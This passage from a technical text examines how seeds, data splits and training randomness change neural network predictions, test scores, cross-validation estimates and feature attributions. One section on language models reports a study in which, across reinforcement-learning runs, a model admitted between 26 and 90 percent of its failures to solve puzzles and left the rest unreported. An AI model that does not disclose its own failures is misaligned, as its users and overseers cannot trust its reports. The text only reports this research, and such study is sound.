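| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7 |
| Rounding | 0.22 | 10.5 |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7 |
| One starting weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 | 10.6 |

The last row shows the effect of changing the final binary digit of one randomly chosen weight, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of networks that differed only in this way, the gap in accuracy was 0.2 points after one pass through the training data, 2.3 after two and 10.4 after three. Both networks ended up about 90 percent accurate.

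The difference grows because each training step depends on the one before. If one weight differs slightly between two networks, their outputs on the first batch also differ slightly, so all their other weights differ by the time they reach the second batch. A small difference can also make a unit active for an example in one network but inactive in the other, which makes their next updates differ more.

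A linear model doesn't amplify differences like this. When Summers and Dinneen made the same one-digit change to linear models, no test predictions changed. A linear model's loss has no separate minima for two runs to end up in, and the training steps keep the runs close together. Adding a single hidden layer brought the variation back, with a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.28 points.

Every source sets off the same amplification, so combining sources barely increases churn. Four sources that each cause churn of about 10.6 percent alone cause only 10.7 percent together. Similarly, if you roll two dice and check whether the total is odd or even, the answer changes half the time whether you re-roll one die or both. Fixing the starting weights would therefore have left churn on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged as long as the example order still varied.

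If changing one digit of one weight is enough to produce the full effect of a new seed, replacing a few training examples probably is too. Two networks trained with the same seed on slightly different data will then disagree partly because training amplifies small changes, so holding the seed fixed does not isolate the effect of the data. Developers can isolate it by averaging over several seeds for each training sample.

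Amplification was less complete on MNIST, a set of handwritten numerals that networks classify with about 99 percent accuracy. The one-digit change caused churn of 0.30 percent, compared with 0.56 percent for all sources of randomness together.

### When two runs separate

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when in training the runs separate. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen point, copied it, and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then trained both networks with identical batches and random choices, so any later difference had to come from that change.

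They compared the finished networks mainly by the loss barrier between them. To calculate it, they mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions and recorded how far the loss rose above that of the original networks. A barrier near zero means that the networks have settled in the same low region of the loss, while a high barrier means that they have reached different regions.

Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a high barrier. The same kind of change had much less effect when made 0.5 percent of the way through training. When the change was made halfway through, the barrier stayed at zero unless the change was very large, about a tenth of the scale of the starting weights. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start, using larger batches, and using a wider, shallower network all made training less sensitive, but even a combination of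 these settings did not remove the sensitivity at the start.

Controlling just the first few steps of training does not prevent most disagreement. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for a number of passes through the data and only then let the example order or another source of randomness vary. After 50 identical passes out of 500, the final accuracies still varied almost as much as if the runs had differed from the beginning. The variation fell only gradually as the number of identical passes increased.

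The two experiments are compatible because they differ in what they change and what they measure. Kwok and colleagues made one small change and kept everything afterwards the same, while Summers and Dinneen let new random differences enter at every later step. Two networks can also have no barrier between them and still classify some examples differently, so controlling the first steps may allow their weights to be averaged but doesn't guarantee that their predictions will match.

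### Starting weights, example order and dropout

The near-equality that Summers and Dinneen found does not hold for every kind of network. Apicella and colleagues trained 100 networks under each of four conditions, varying the starting weights, the example order, dropout, or all three. They did this on three tabular and two image datasets, with four batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of test accuracy for batches of 32.

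| What changed | Spoken letters | Handwritten digits | Waveforms | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Example order | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Dropout | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| All three | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

On the tabular data (the first three columns), starting weights usually had the largest effect, though only by a small margin for the waveforms. On the images, the sources had similar effects. The effects were again not additive. If the three sources had contributed independently on the spoken letters, changing them all would have given a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, but it was actually 1.5.

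Starting weights also caused the most disagreement between predictions on the tabular data. Apicella and colleagues measured this by ambiguity among the networks whose accuracy was close to the best. Fewer networks came that close when the starting weights varied, which would normally lower ambiguity, so the higher ambiguity is good evidence of a real difference. Varying all three sources gave results similar to varying starting weights alone. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in which features the networks relied on.

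The reason tabular data and images differ is less clear. Apicella and colleagues used a plain two-layer network for the tables and a 20-layer image network for the photographs, so, as they point out, their experiment cannot separate the effect of the data type from that of the network type. The learning rate also differed, at 0.001 for the tables and 0.1 for the images. With very small steps, two networks that start from the same weights may stay fairly close regardless of the order of the examples, which would leave the starting weights as the main source of disagreement. Training the same network at both rates would test this.

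All these networks had the same training set, so the comparison cannot show how much the choice of training examples matters.

### Seeds compared with the training sample

Miller and Blume simulated patients with five recorded features, three of which affected the outcome. They trained each type of model 100 times on new samples and another 100 times on one fixed sample with different seeds. They did this with 500 training patients and again with 5,000. The table gives the average width of the 95 percent range of predictions for patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5.

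| Model | Training patients | New samples | New seeds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact fitting | 500 | 0.260 | 0 |
| | 5,000 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, fitted in random batches | 500 | 0.240 | 0.083 |
| | 5,000 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 500 | 0.389 | 0.107 |
| | 5,000 | 0.128 | 0.069 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 500 | 0.491 | 0.137 |
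| | 5,000 | 0.154 | 0.093 |

Miller and Blume conclude that seeds alone can cause about as much variation in a network's predictions as resampling the training data. Their figures support this much better for 5,000 patients than for 500. For the larger network, the range from seeds alone was 60 percent as wide as the range from new samples with 5,000 patients, but only 28 percent as wide with 500. Widths behave like standard deviations, so we square these ratios to compare variances, and find that the seed accounts for roughly 36 percent of the variance with 5,000 patients and 8 percent with 500.

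The seed accounts for a larger share of the disagreement when the outcome is a treatment decision. For the same patients and the same network, the average flip rate with 500 training patients was 0.398 for new samples and 0.062 for new seeds, so the seed's share was about 16 percent. With 5,000 training patients, the rates were 0.155 and 0.069, and the seed's share was about 45 percent. These shares are approximate because each seeds-only figure comes from one fixed training sample, equivalent to a single row of the table in the crossed design above.

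More data reduced the effect of the sample faster than the effect of the seed. With ten times as many patients, the larger network's range from new samples became about 3.2 times narrower, close to the square root of ten that standard sampling theory would predict for a simple model. Its range from seeds became only 1.5 times narrower. If this pattern is general, the seed will matter little relative to the sample in small datasets and more in large ones.

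The two versions of logistic regression show that seeds can matter even when a model has a single best solution. With exact fitting, the seed made no difference. When Miller and Blume fitted the model in random batches, as developers do with networks, seeds caused nearly as much variation as new samples of 5,000 patients. The fitting must have stopped near the best solution, at a slightly different place each time. Some of the seed variation in their networks may have the same cause, and if so, a developer could reduce it by training for longer or lowering the learning rate towards the end.

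Miller and Blume also used data from GUSTO-I, the heart-attack trial described earlier. The networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression, both when the sample changed and when only the seed changed.

### Why studies point to different sources

In the chemistry experiments, churn seems to depend far more on the training sample than on the seed. Prastalo and Jablonka did not measure churn from seeds alone, but one of their tests gives indirect evidence. They trained five networks on the same bootstrap sample with different starting weights and averaged their predictions, which should cancel about four fifths of the seed variance. If seeds caused much of the churn, two such averages from different bootstrap samples should disagree much less often than two single networks do. But averaging changed churn by 0.6 percentage points or less on eight of the nine datasets.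 On BACE, for example, churn fell from 16.1 to 15.8 percent.

The exception was MOF-thermal, the dataset on the heat stability of porous crystals, where churn fell from 21.8 to 17.2 percent, so seeds clearly contributed there. MOF-thermal is also the only one of the nine datasets whose inputs do not include a list of chemical fragments, but one dataset is not enough to show that this is why it differed.

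In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time on several tasks and found that resampling the data changed test scores more than changing the starting weights or example order did. They resampled the test examples as well as the training examples, so part of the effect was the ordinary sampling error of a test score. Their result doesn't show that the training sample causes most of the disagreement between individual predictions.

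Several differences between the studies could explain why they disagree:

- **Dataset size.** The estimated seed share rises from 8 to 36 percent between 500 and 5,000 simulated patients, and it is about 88 percent for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Size can't be the whole explanation, because averaging over seeds hardly reduced churn on AMES, which has 4,658 training molecules.
- **The size of the change in the data.** A company that adds a few new records to a large dataset changes far less than a researcher who draws a new bootstrap sample, so the sample will probably matter less and amplification relatively more.
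- **The network and how it is trained.** Summers and Dinneen found that churn from all random sources on CIFAR-10 fell from 20.1 percent with a 6-layer network to 10.7 percent with 14 layers and 4.8 percent with 18. A long training run at a high learning rate also gives small differences more opportunity to grow than the 30 passes in the chemistry experiments.
- **Pretraining.** Developers often start from a network that has already learned from a larger dataset. Kwok and colleagues found that such networks were far less sensitive to small changes than networks with random starting weights.
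- **What the researchers measure.** Some studies compare test scores and others compare individual predictions, which can vary much more.

None of these studies varied all the factors together, so a developer can't reliably tell from them which source will cause the most disagreement. A small crossed design on the developer's own dataset would give a better answer. Training on each of five samples with the same four seeds takes only 20 runs.

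Changing the split sometimes has little effect on the results, as Fanaskov, Trifonov and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Learning for Subspace Regression* when they trained networks to speed up the numerical solution of physics equations. This may be partly because the correct answers in their training data were calculated rather than taken from noisy measurements.

### How disagreement changes with more data

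Some tasks are harder than others, so comparing datasets of different sizes does not isolate the effect of size. Prastalo and Jablonka's BACE series avoids this problem by keeping the task the same. The table gives more of the series, along with symmetric KL.

| Molecules in the pool | Symmetric KL | Churn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.89 | 18.2 |
| 400 | 0.80 | 18.7 |
| 600 | 0.57 | 15.0 |
| 800 | 0.55 | 14.9 |
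| 900 | 0.73 | 17.4 |
| 968 | 0.75 | 16.1 |

They summarised the trend in symmetric KL as a slope of −0.20 on logarithmic scales, which means that

symmetric KL ≈ constant × M^(−0.20)

where M is the number of molecules. Doubling the data would reduce symmetric KL by only about 13 percent, and halving it would take 32 times as much data. For a simple model such as logistic regression, theory predicts a slope of about −1, so that doubling the data halves symmetric KL.

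The slope only loosely describes how symmetric KL changed with the number of molecules. Most of the decline came between 400 and 600 molecules, and symmetric KL rose again above 800. Averaged over three different splits, it was 0.83 with 200 molecules, 0.62 with 800 and 0.69 with all 968. These results are too uneven to predict what would happen with several thousand molecules.

The training schedule may have hidden part of the benefit of extra data. Every network made the same number of passes through its training data, so those trained on 968 molecules took about 480 steps and those trained on 200 took about 120. Longer training tends to make a network more confident, and symmetric KL rises steeply when two networks are confident of opposite answers. Repeating the series with the same number of steps for every size would separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training.

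### Seeds in language models

A language model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Its developers first pretrain it on a large collection of text, then usually fine-tune it for particular tasks. The seed can affect both stages.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five pretraining runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, all very small by current standards. It measured the average KL divergence between the models' predicted probabilities at many points in training.

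Between about steps 16 and 256, the models learned how common each word is, and their predictions became very similar. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they began to use the preceding words, and their predictions became much less similar even though every model's loss kept falling. After that, the larger models' predictions slowly became more similar again, while the smallest models' predictions ended up about as different from each other as they were at the start.

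Fehlauer and colleagues found that the models largely agreed about common words and grammatical words such as "the", but disagreed more about nouns, verbs and adjectives. For rare words, the models disagreed more at the end of training than before it began.

Average test scores can look steadier. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares language models from three seeds on 34 grammatical patterns under 96 training conditions. It converts each score to a scale from 0 to 1. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, but a tenth of the gaps were above 0.16. The largest gaps tended to be on patterns the models had learned poorly. The full range is probably wider, since the comparison covers only three seeds.

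The seed can also determine whether pretraining works. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) describes four runs that differed only in the seed, with meaningless text mixed into the training data. In two of them the loss shot up and stayed high, while the other two remained usable. None of 20 seeds failed in this way on clean text.

Pretraining generally makes later fine-tuning less sensitive to small changes, but more of it does not always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model, that had been pretrained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the highest loss barriers. OLMo, a larger model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, also became more sensitive with longer pretraining. The experiments measured loss barriers but not how many answers changed.

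Reinforcement learning seems particularly prone to amplifying small differences, because the model learns from its own answers, and a small change in those answers changes what it learns next. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights to solve arithmetic puzzles, rewarding it only for correct solutions. They repeated the training 20 times and recorded how often the model admitted that it had failed to solve a puzzle. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34 and 49 percent, but the share of failures admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent.

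Feng and colleagues found that rounding differences alone can greatly change a model's behavior. They kept the seed and example order fixed and changed only how the hardware divided each batch into smaller pieces, which would make no difference if the arithmetic were exact. Across six ways of dividing the batch, the share of its failures that the model reported ranged from 19 to 85 percent. When they repeated a run with the same division, the result was identical every time.

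The differences could also arise late in training. Feng and colleagues restarted training from one checkpoint saved halfway through and varied only the random sampling of the model's later answers. In the most extreme of eight such tests, ten continuations ended with admission rates between 11 and 88 percent. The typical spread was much smaller, with a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

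They then tested whether the wide variation was specific to admitting failure. They taught the model to say "Thanks for the question" in some answers, with nothing in the puzzle to show when. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers containing the phrase ranged from 0 to 90 percent across runs. When a marker in the puzzle showed whether to use the phrase, 19 of the 20 runs followed the rule perfectly. Both cases had the same kind of source of randomness, but the behaviour varied widely only when the training data didn't determine when to use the phrase.

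## Judging how far a test score depends on the split

The uncertainty that comes from the choice of test examples is easy to calculate. Suppose a network classifies 90 percent of all possible cases correctly, and its developer tests it on 1,000 of them. The standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) = 0.0095

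or 0.95 percentage points. About 95 percent of such test sets would give a score between 88.1 and 91.9 percent. Halving the standard error takes four times as many test cases, so it is 3 points with 100 cases and 0.3 points with 10,000.

An improvement of one point on 1,000 test cases is about the size of the score's standard error. Reporting only the best score from several splits also tends to overstate accuracy, and Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* that developers who rely on a single split may be tempted to do this. If a developer tried ten independent test sets of 1,000 cases, the highest score would on average be about 1.5 points above the true accuracy.

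### Lucky seeds

Retraining with a new seed also changes the test score. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, Jordan (2023) examined whether the seeds with the highest scores produce better networks. He trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. After 64 passes through the training data, the networks averaged 94.42 percent on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, and some runs scored above 95 percent.

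Jordan then divided the test images into two halves of 5,000 to check whether some seeds produced better networks, which should do well on both halves. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. Retraining many times and keeping the highest scorer would therefore have gained almost nothing on new images.

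The reason is that the networks' errors were almost independent from one image to the next, so knowing that a run misclassified one image hardly helps predict whether it misclassified another. For example, 36.2 percent of runs classified one test image correctly and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 22.0 percent of runs would classify both correctly, and 21.8 percent did. Only five of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images differed from independence by more than two percentage points.

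If errors are independent, the variance of the test score over seeds is

(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i. An image that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, adds nothing to the sum. This is why changing the seed moves the CIFAR-10 score less than drawing a new test set would. The standard error for a new test set is about 0.23 points.

The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points over seeds, and the observed figure was 0.149. The small excess is informative. If some networks were better overall, they would tend to be right on many images together, and the scores would vary more than independent errors allow. Jordan proves that the excess gives an unbiased estimate of how much true accuracy varies between runs:

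variance of true accuracy = n/(n − 1) × [variance of test accuracy − (1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

For CIFAR-10, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.033 percentage points. The result was similar for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Their test scores averaged 71.0 percent with a standard deviation of 0.118 points, but the estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 points.

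### Predicting the spread from a single run

Test scores have to vary in this way if the collection of runs is calibrated, the condition under which churn equals the error rate. With two classes, suppose a share q of runs predict "positive" for an example. The variance of its error over runs is q(1 − q), and under calibration its expected error rate is 2q(1 − q). The variance is half the error rate, so if true accuracy hardly varies,

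variance of the test score over seeds ≈ error rate/(2n)

For a network with 90 percent accuracy on 1,000 cases, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.71 points. Jordan compared the formula with the actual spread on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it accounted for 99.6 percent of the differences in spread between tasks. A developer can apply the formula after a single training run.

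The BACE networks disagreed less often than they were wrong, so they were not calibrated. For two classes, however, churn can replace the error rate in the formula. If errors are independent, the difference in accuracy between two networks has a standard deviation of √(churn/n). With churn of 16.1 percent on 242 molecules, the standard deviation is 2.6 points and the expected average gap is about 2.1 points. The typical observed gap was 1.8 points. The differences in accuracy on BACE are therefore no larger than they would be if all the networks were equally good, even though the networks had different training samples and seeds.

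### Where some runs really are better

Jordan also found cases in which retraining changed true accuracy substantially.

| Network and task | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
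| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

After only four passes through the training data, CIFAR-10 networks that did well on one half of the test images tended to do well on the other half too. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller model, the top 15 percent of runs on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For the larger model, most of the variation between runs reflected real differences in model quality, so it makes sense to train several times and keep the run that does best on the validation set.

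The same 1,000 networks also differed in true accuracy when the test images came from a different source than the training images. On sketches of the ImageNet categories, the estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.257 points, more than seven times the figure for ordinary ImageNet photographs. It was about 0.18 points on each of two other collections of unusual images, and 0.071 points on a newer set of photographs designed to resemble the original test set. Two networks that are equally accurate on a standard test set can therefore differ in accuracy on other kinds of data.

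These estimates cover the seed only, because all the runs for a task had the same training data.

Individual predictions vary between runs even when true accuracy is almost constant. When Jordan trained CIFAR-10 networks for 128 passes, two networks with different seeds gave different predictions for 5.19 percent of test images, or about 519. Accuracy barely changed because each network was right on about as many of those images as the other. If a medical scan is like the image that 36.2 percent of runs classified correctly, the patient's diagnosis depends largely on the seed.

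### Cross-validation

With a small dataset, a single test set gives an imprecise score, and enlarging the test set leaves fewer examples for training. Cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing. In k-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the data into k equal parts, or folds, trains a network on all but one fold, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until each fold has served as the test set once. The developer then averages the results over all the test predictions. Developers can also repeat the procedure with new random folds, or draw many random splits and average the scores.

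The scores from different folds are not independent. With ten folds, any two training sets share eight ninths of their examples, and each network's test examples are training examples for the other nine networks. An unusual group of examples can therefore affect several scores at once.

The usual standard error ignores this. It divides the standard deviation of the n individual errors by √n, as though they were independent. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, give the full variance of the average error:

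(1/n)a₁ + ((n/k − 1)/n)a₂ + ((n − n/k)/n)a₃

Here a₁ is the variance of one example's error, a₂ is the covariance between the errors of two examples in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance for examples in different folds. The covariances are typically positive, so the usual standard error, which includes only the first term, is too small.

In one simulation, Bates and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 90 examples with 1,000 features. The usual 90 percent intervals missed the true error rate 31 percent of the time instead of the expected 10 percent. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to bring the miss rate down to 10 percent.

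### Correcting the standard error

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no variance estimator based on a single k-fold run can be unbiased for every data distribution. Estimating a₂ and a₃ from the run's results and adding the missing terms therefore cannot remove the bias for every distribution.

The difficulty is that the true average error, μ, is unknown. From one run, a developer can calculate the average squared error, the average product of two errors in the same fold, and the average product of two errors in different folds. Their expected values are a₁ + μ², a₂ + μ² and a₃ + μ², which gives three equations with four unknowns. The three weights in the variance formula add up to 1, so the weighted sum of the three averages has an expected value of the variance plus μ². One run provides no unbiased way to remove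 the μ². The theorem doesn't rule out approximations that are good enough in practice, or procedures that use more than one run.

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a widely used approximation for repeated random splits. Suppose a developer scores a model on J splits, and any two scores have correlation ρ. The variance of their average, relative to the variance s² that the developer observes among the scores, is

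1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)

If the scores were independent, only 1/J would remain. Nadeau and Bengio set ρ to the share of the data in the test set, which would be exactly right if the model's predictions did not depend on which examples it trained on. The second term then becomes the number of test examples divided by the number of training examples:

corrected variance = (1/J + n_test/n_train) × s²

For ten splits that each use 90 percent of the data for training, the factor is 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.21 instead of 0.10. If the ten scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the correction raises the standard error from 0.63 to 0.92 points and widens the 95 percent interval from about 1.4 points either side of the average to about 2.1.

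The correction also shows that repeating the split reduces only the variation caused by how the data is divided. With 100 splits the factor falls to 0.12, but it can never fall below 1/9, because every split draws on the same dataset. Only more data can reduce the variation caused by which examples that dataset contains. The correction is still an approximation, because predictions do depend on the training examples, and overlapping training sets can make the true correlation larger than Nadeau and Bengio assume.

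Bates and colleagues avoid that assumption with nested cross-validation. It sets one fold aside, runs ordinary cross-validation on the others, and compares the resulting estimate with the score on the fold set aside. Part of the gap is ordinary sampling error in that fold, which the method subtracts. Averaging over many repetitions shows how far cross-validation estimates tend to be from the true error rate. In a simulation like the one above, the new intervals failed to contain the true error rate about 13 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the usual ones. Bates and colleagues used ten folds and 200 repetitions, which requires more than 10,000 model fits and is practical for a regression but rarely for a large neural network.

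### Which model the estimate describes

A developer who wants to release a particular network needs to know how accurate that network is. Cross-validation trains and tests k networks, but the developer usually releases another one, trained on all the data. Bates and colleagues show that for ordinary linear regression, the cross-validation estimate is closer to the average error of models trained on many similar datasets than to the error of the particular model being assessed.

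Their proof assumes normally distributed noise of constant size, which makes the fitted coefficients statistically independent of the residuals (the differences between the model's predictions and the training outcomes). The model's true error depends only on its coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals. Once the features are fixed, the estimate therefore contains no information about whether this model's coefficients turned out better or worse than usual. In simulations with logistic regression, the estimate did track the particular model's error, but weakly. There is no such proof for neural networks, but it is still safest to treat a cross-validation score as a measure of the training procedure, and to score a network intended for release on examples kept out of its training.

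Pan and colleagues combine both kinds of information. They take the score of one particular model on its own test set and pull it towards the average score from other random splits. The pull is stronger when the test set is small and weaker when models from different splits really differ. One version of their estimator is

(score/σ² + average/τ²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

where σ is the standard error of the model's own score and τ is the standard deviation of true performance between models. Suppose a model's error rate on its test set is 20 percent with a standard error of 4 points, the average over other splits is 25 percent, and τ is 2 points. The combined estimate is 24 percent.

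Pan and colleagues tested the method on data about bicycle rentals, training random forests on 80 records and testing them on 220. The combined estimates had about 5 percent less error than those from either the single split or ordinary cross-validation. With a very small or very large test set, the method roughly matched whichever of the two was better. Its intervals usually had close to their intended coverage, though in simulations some 95 percent intervals covered the truth only 85 percent of the time. The models tested were regressions and random forests, and a neural network would need retraining for each of the 40 or so splits.

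### Fixed and random splits

Many public datasets come with a fixed split, which makes results easy to compare because every research group trains and tests on the same examples. But a method may rank first partly because it happens to suit that test set. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, tested this on programs that label each word in a text as a noun, verb or other part of speech. The programs were published between 2000 and 2018, and each had claimed the best result on the same standard split. Gorman and Bedrick reproduced the published scores on that split, but some of the rankings did not hold reliably when they divided the data at random. They recommended using random splits for evaluation.

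Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2021) replied in *We Need To Talk About Random Splits* that random splits also make models look too good. The training and test examples still come from the same collection, often from the same period and sources, whereas people will use the model on new text. They tried deliberately difficult splits, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Even the hardest of these often gave lower error rates than newly collected data of the same general kind. They recommend using several independently collected test sets or, if that isn't possible, several deliberately biased splits.

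The two papers address different risks: random splits show whether a ranking depends on how someone happened to divide one collection, and new test sets show whether it holds outside that collection. Jordan's results support the concern about new data, since networks that were equally good on ImageNet differed on sketches. A research group can report the fixed split so that others can compare results, add random splits to check the ranking, and use independently collected data before claiming that a model will work in practice.

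### Better ways to divide the data

A **stratified split** keeps the proportion of each class the same in the training and test sets. If 10 percent of patients have a disease, a random test set of 100 patients could easily contain five cases or 15, while a stratified one contains ten. The gain in precision depends on how much accuracy differs between classes. Suppose a model is right for 95 percent of healthy patients and 45 percent of ill ones, so its overall accuracy is 90 percent. With 1,000 test patients, stratifying reduces the standard error from 0.95 to 0.82 percentage points. Stratifying also ensures that the test set has enough cases of the rarer class to calculate a separate score.

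A **grouped split** keeps related examples together, such as by placing all the scans of one patient in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the network may recognise the patient rather than the disease, and its score will be too high. Grouping removes this error but often makes the score vary more, because 1,000 scans of 50 patients contain less information than scans of 1,000 patients. If each patient has 20 scans and the errors on any two of them have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large as the simple formula gives. The standard error for new patients is then about 2.1 points rather than 0.95.

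A **representative split** goes further than stratifying by matching the training and test sets on many features at once. Developers can choose a test set whose features are distributed as much like the whole dataset's as possible. This avoids unusual splits, but the usual standard error no longer applies because the test set isn't a random sample. Some methods also introduce bias. The Kennard–Stone method, which chemists often use, fills the training set by repeatedly adding the example farthest from those it already contains. The most unusual examples end up in the training set and the test examples mostly lie between them, which makes the test easier than real use.

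### Comparing two models on the same test set

The split matters less when a developer only wants to know which of two models is better. If both models take the same test, an unusually hard set of examples lowers both scores. Only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If b examples favour one model and c favour the other, the standard error of the difference is

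(1/n) × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)

Two models are much easier to compare on the same test if they make mostly the same mistakes. Suppose they score 90 and 91 percent on 1,000 cases. If they had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be 1.3 points. On the same test, it is 0.71 points if only the weaker model is right on 20 cases and only the stronger on 30, and 0.37 points if those counts are 2 and 12. The one-point gain would be well within chance with either of the two larger standard errors and fairly convincing with the smallest.

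This calculation compares two trained networks, but a researcher who claims that one training method is better than another also has to allow for the seed and the training sample. A good design is to train networks with both methods on each of several splits, using several seeds, and apply the Nadeau and Bengio correction to the differences in score. Jordan notes that the two best published methods on CIFAR-10 were less than one point apart for most of the benchmark's history, while an earlier researcher had found seeds whose scores differed by 1.3 points. A comparison of single runs could easily have put the two methods in the wrong order.

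### Adding a stability term to cross-validation

Developers also use cross-validation to choose settings, such as the depth of a decision tree. This creates a bias similar to picking the best of several splits. The more combinations of settings a developer tries, the more likely that the best score was partly due to luck, in which case the chosen settings will score worse on new data.

Cory-Wright and Gómez (2026), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, propose choosing settings that also make the model less sensitive to its training data. Their method, which they first put forward in 2025, picks the settings that minimise

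cross-validation error + λ × instability

Instability here means how much the loss on individual examples changes when the developer leaves out one fold. For each fold, the developer compares the model trained without it to the model trained on all the data and averages the absolute change in loss over all the examples. The largest of these averages is the instability. The weight λ controls the trade-off, and the developer chooses it with a further layer of cross-validation. The method takes its general form from a mathematical bound in which the error on new data depends on both terms, but the bound is too loose to use directly.

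Cory-Wright and Gómez tested the method on 13 datasets with three kinds of model. The error on new data fell by an average of 4.85 percent for sparse regression, which uses only a few of the available features, and 2.2 percent for single decision trees. It did not fall for XGBoost, which combines many trees. They suggest that XGBoost is already stable, and the method chose the same settings as ordinary cross-validation in 92 percent of cases.

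The gain for sparse regression did not extend to every kind of dataset. Error fell by about 10 percent on datasets with more examples than features, but rose by about 6 percent on those with more features than examples, where instability is usually worst. The average gain also depends on a single dataset of 44 examples, on which the error halved, and the published figures show no average gain without it.

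The method did give more realistic estimates. For sparse regression, the ordinary cross-validation error was on average 21.8 percent lower than the error on new data, while the new method's estimate was only 0.9 percent lower. Much of this improvement may come from the extra layer of cross-validation, which scores each choice of settings on data that wasn't used to make it. Comparing the method with the same nested procedure with λ fixed at zero would show how much the stability term contributes.

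Cory-Wright and Gómez leave neural networks to future work, which will likely face two problems. For sparse regression, the nested procedure took 40 times as long as ordinary cross-validation, and a similar increase for a network would require a lot of compute. Training also amplifies small changes, so the instability term would partly measure the randomness of training unless developers averaged over several seeds, which would require even more training runs.

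## Checking whether explanations survive retraining

Retraining can change the explanation of a prediction even when the prediction stays the same. This matters to a lender, for example, who has to tell rejected applicants the main reason for the decision. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) simulates such a lender with 25 models. For 43 percent of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason depended on which model the lender used. Five of the models' eight features were closely related kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. The models were ensembles of decision trees, but neural networks have the same problem, and it is often worse.

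### Two ways to calculate an attribution

A feature attribution is a score for how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how fast the model's output f changes when one feature changes slightly:

aⱼ = ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ

If raising a feature by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, that feature's gradient is 2. Calculating the gradients takes one backward pass through the network, as in a training step.

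SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. It starts from the model's average prediction and adds the features of one example in turn. A feature's SHAP value is the change it makes, averaged over all possible orders. Suppose a model's average risk estimate is 0.10. With only a patient's age filled in, the estimate is 0.20. With only blood pressure it is 0.16, and with both it is 0.32. Age adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.16 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.13. Blood pressure adds 0.06 or 0.12, so its value is 0.09. The two values add up to 0.22, the gap between this patient's estimate and the average. In general,

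Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − average prediction

where φⱼ is the SHAP value of feature j.

With dozens of features there are too many orders to try, so a common version, Kernel SHAP, samples combinations of features and fills in the left-out features with values from a small set of background examples. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) used 400 combinations and 25 background examples, so each explanation took 10,000 runs of the model.

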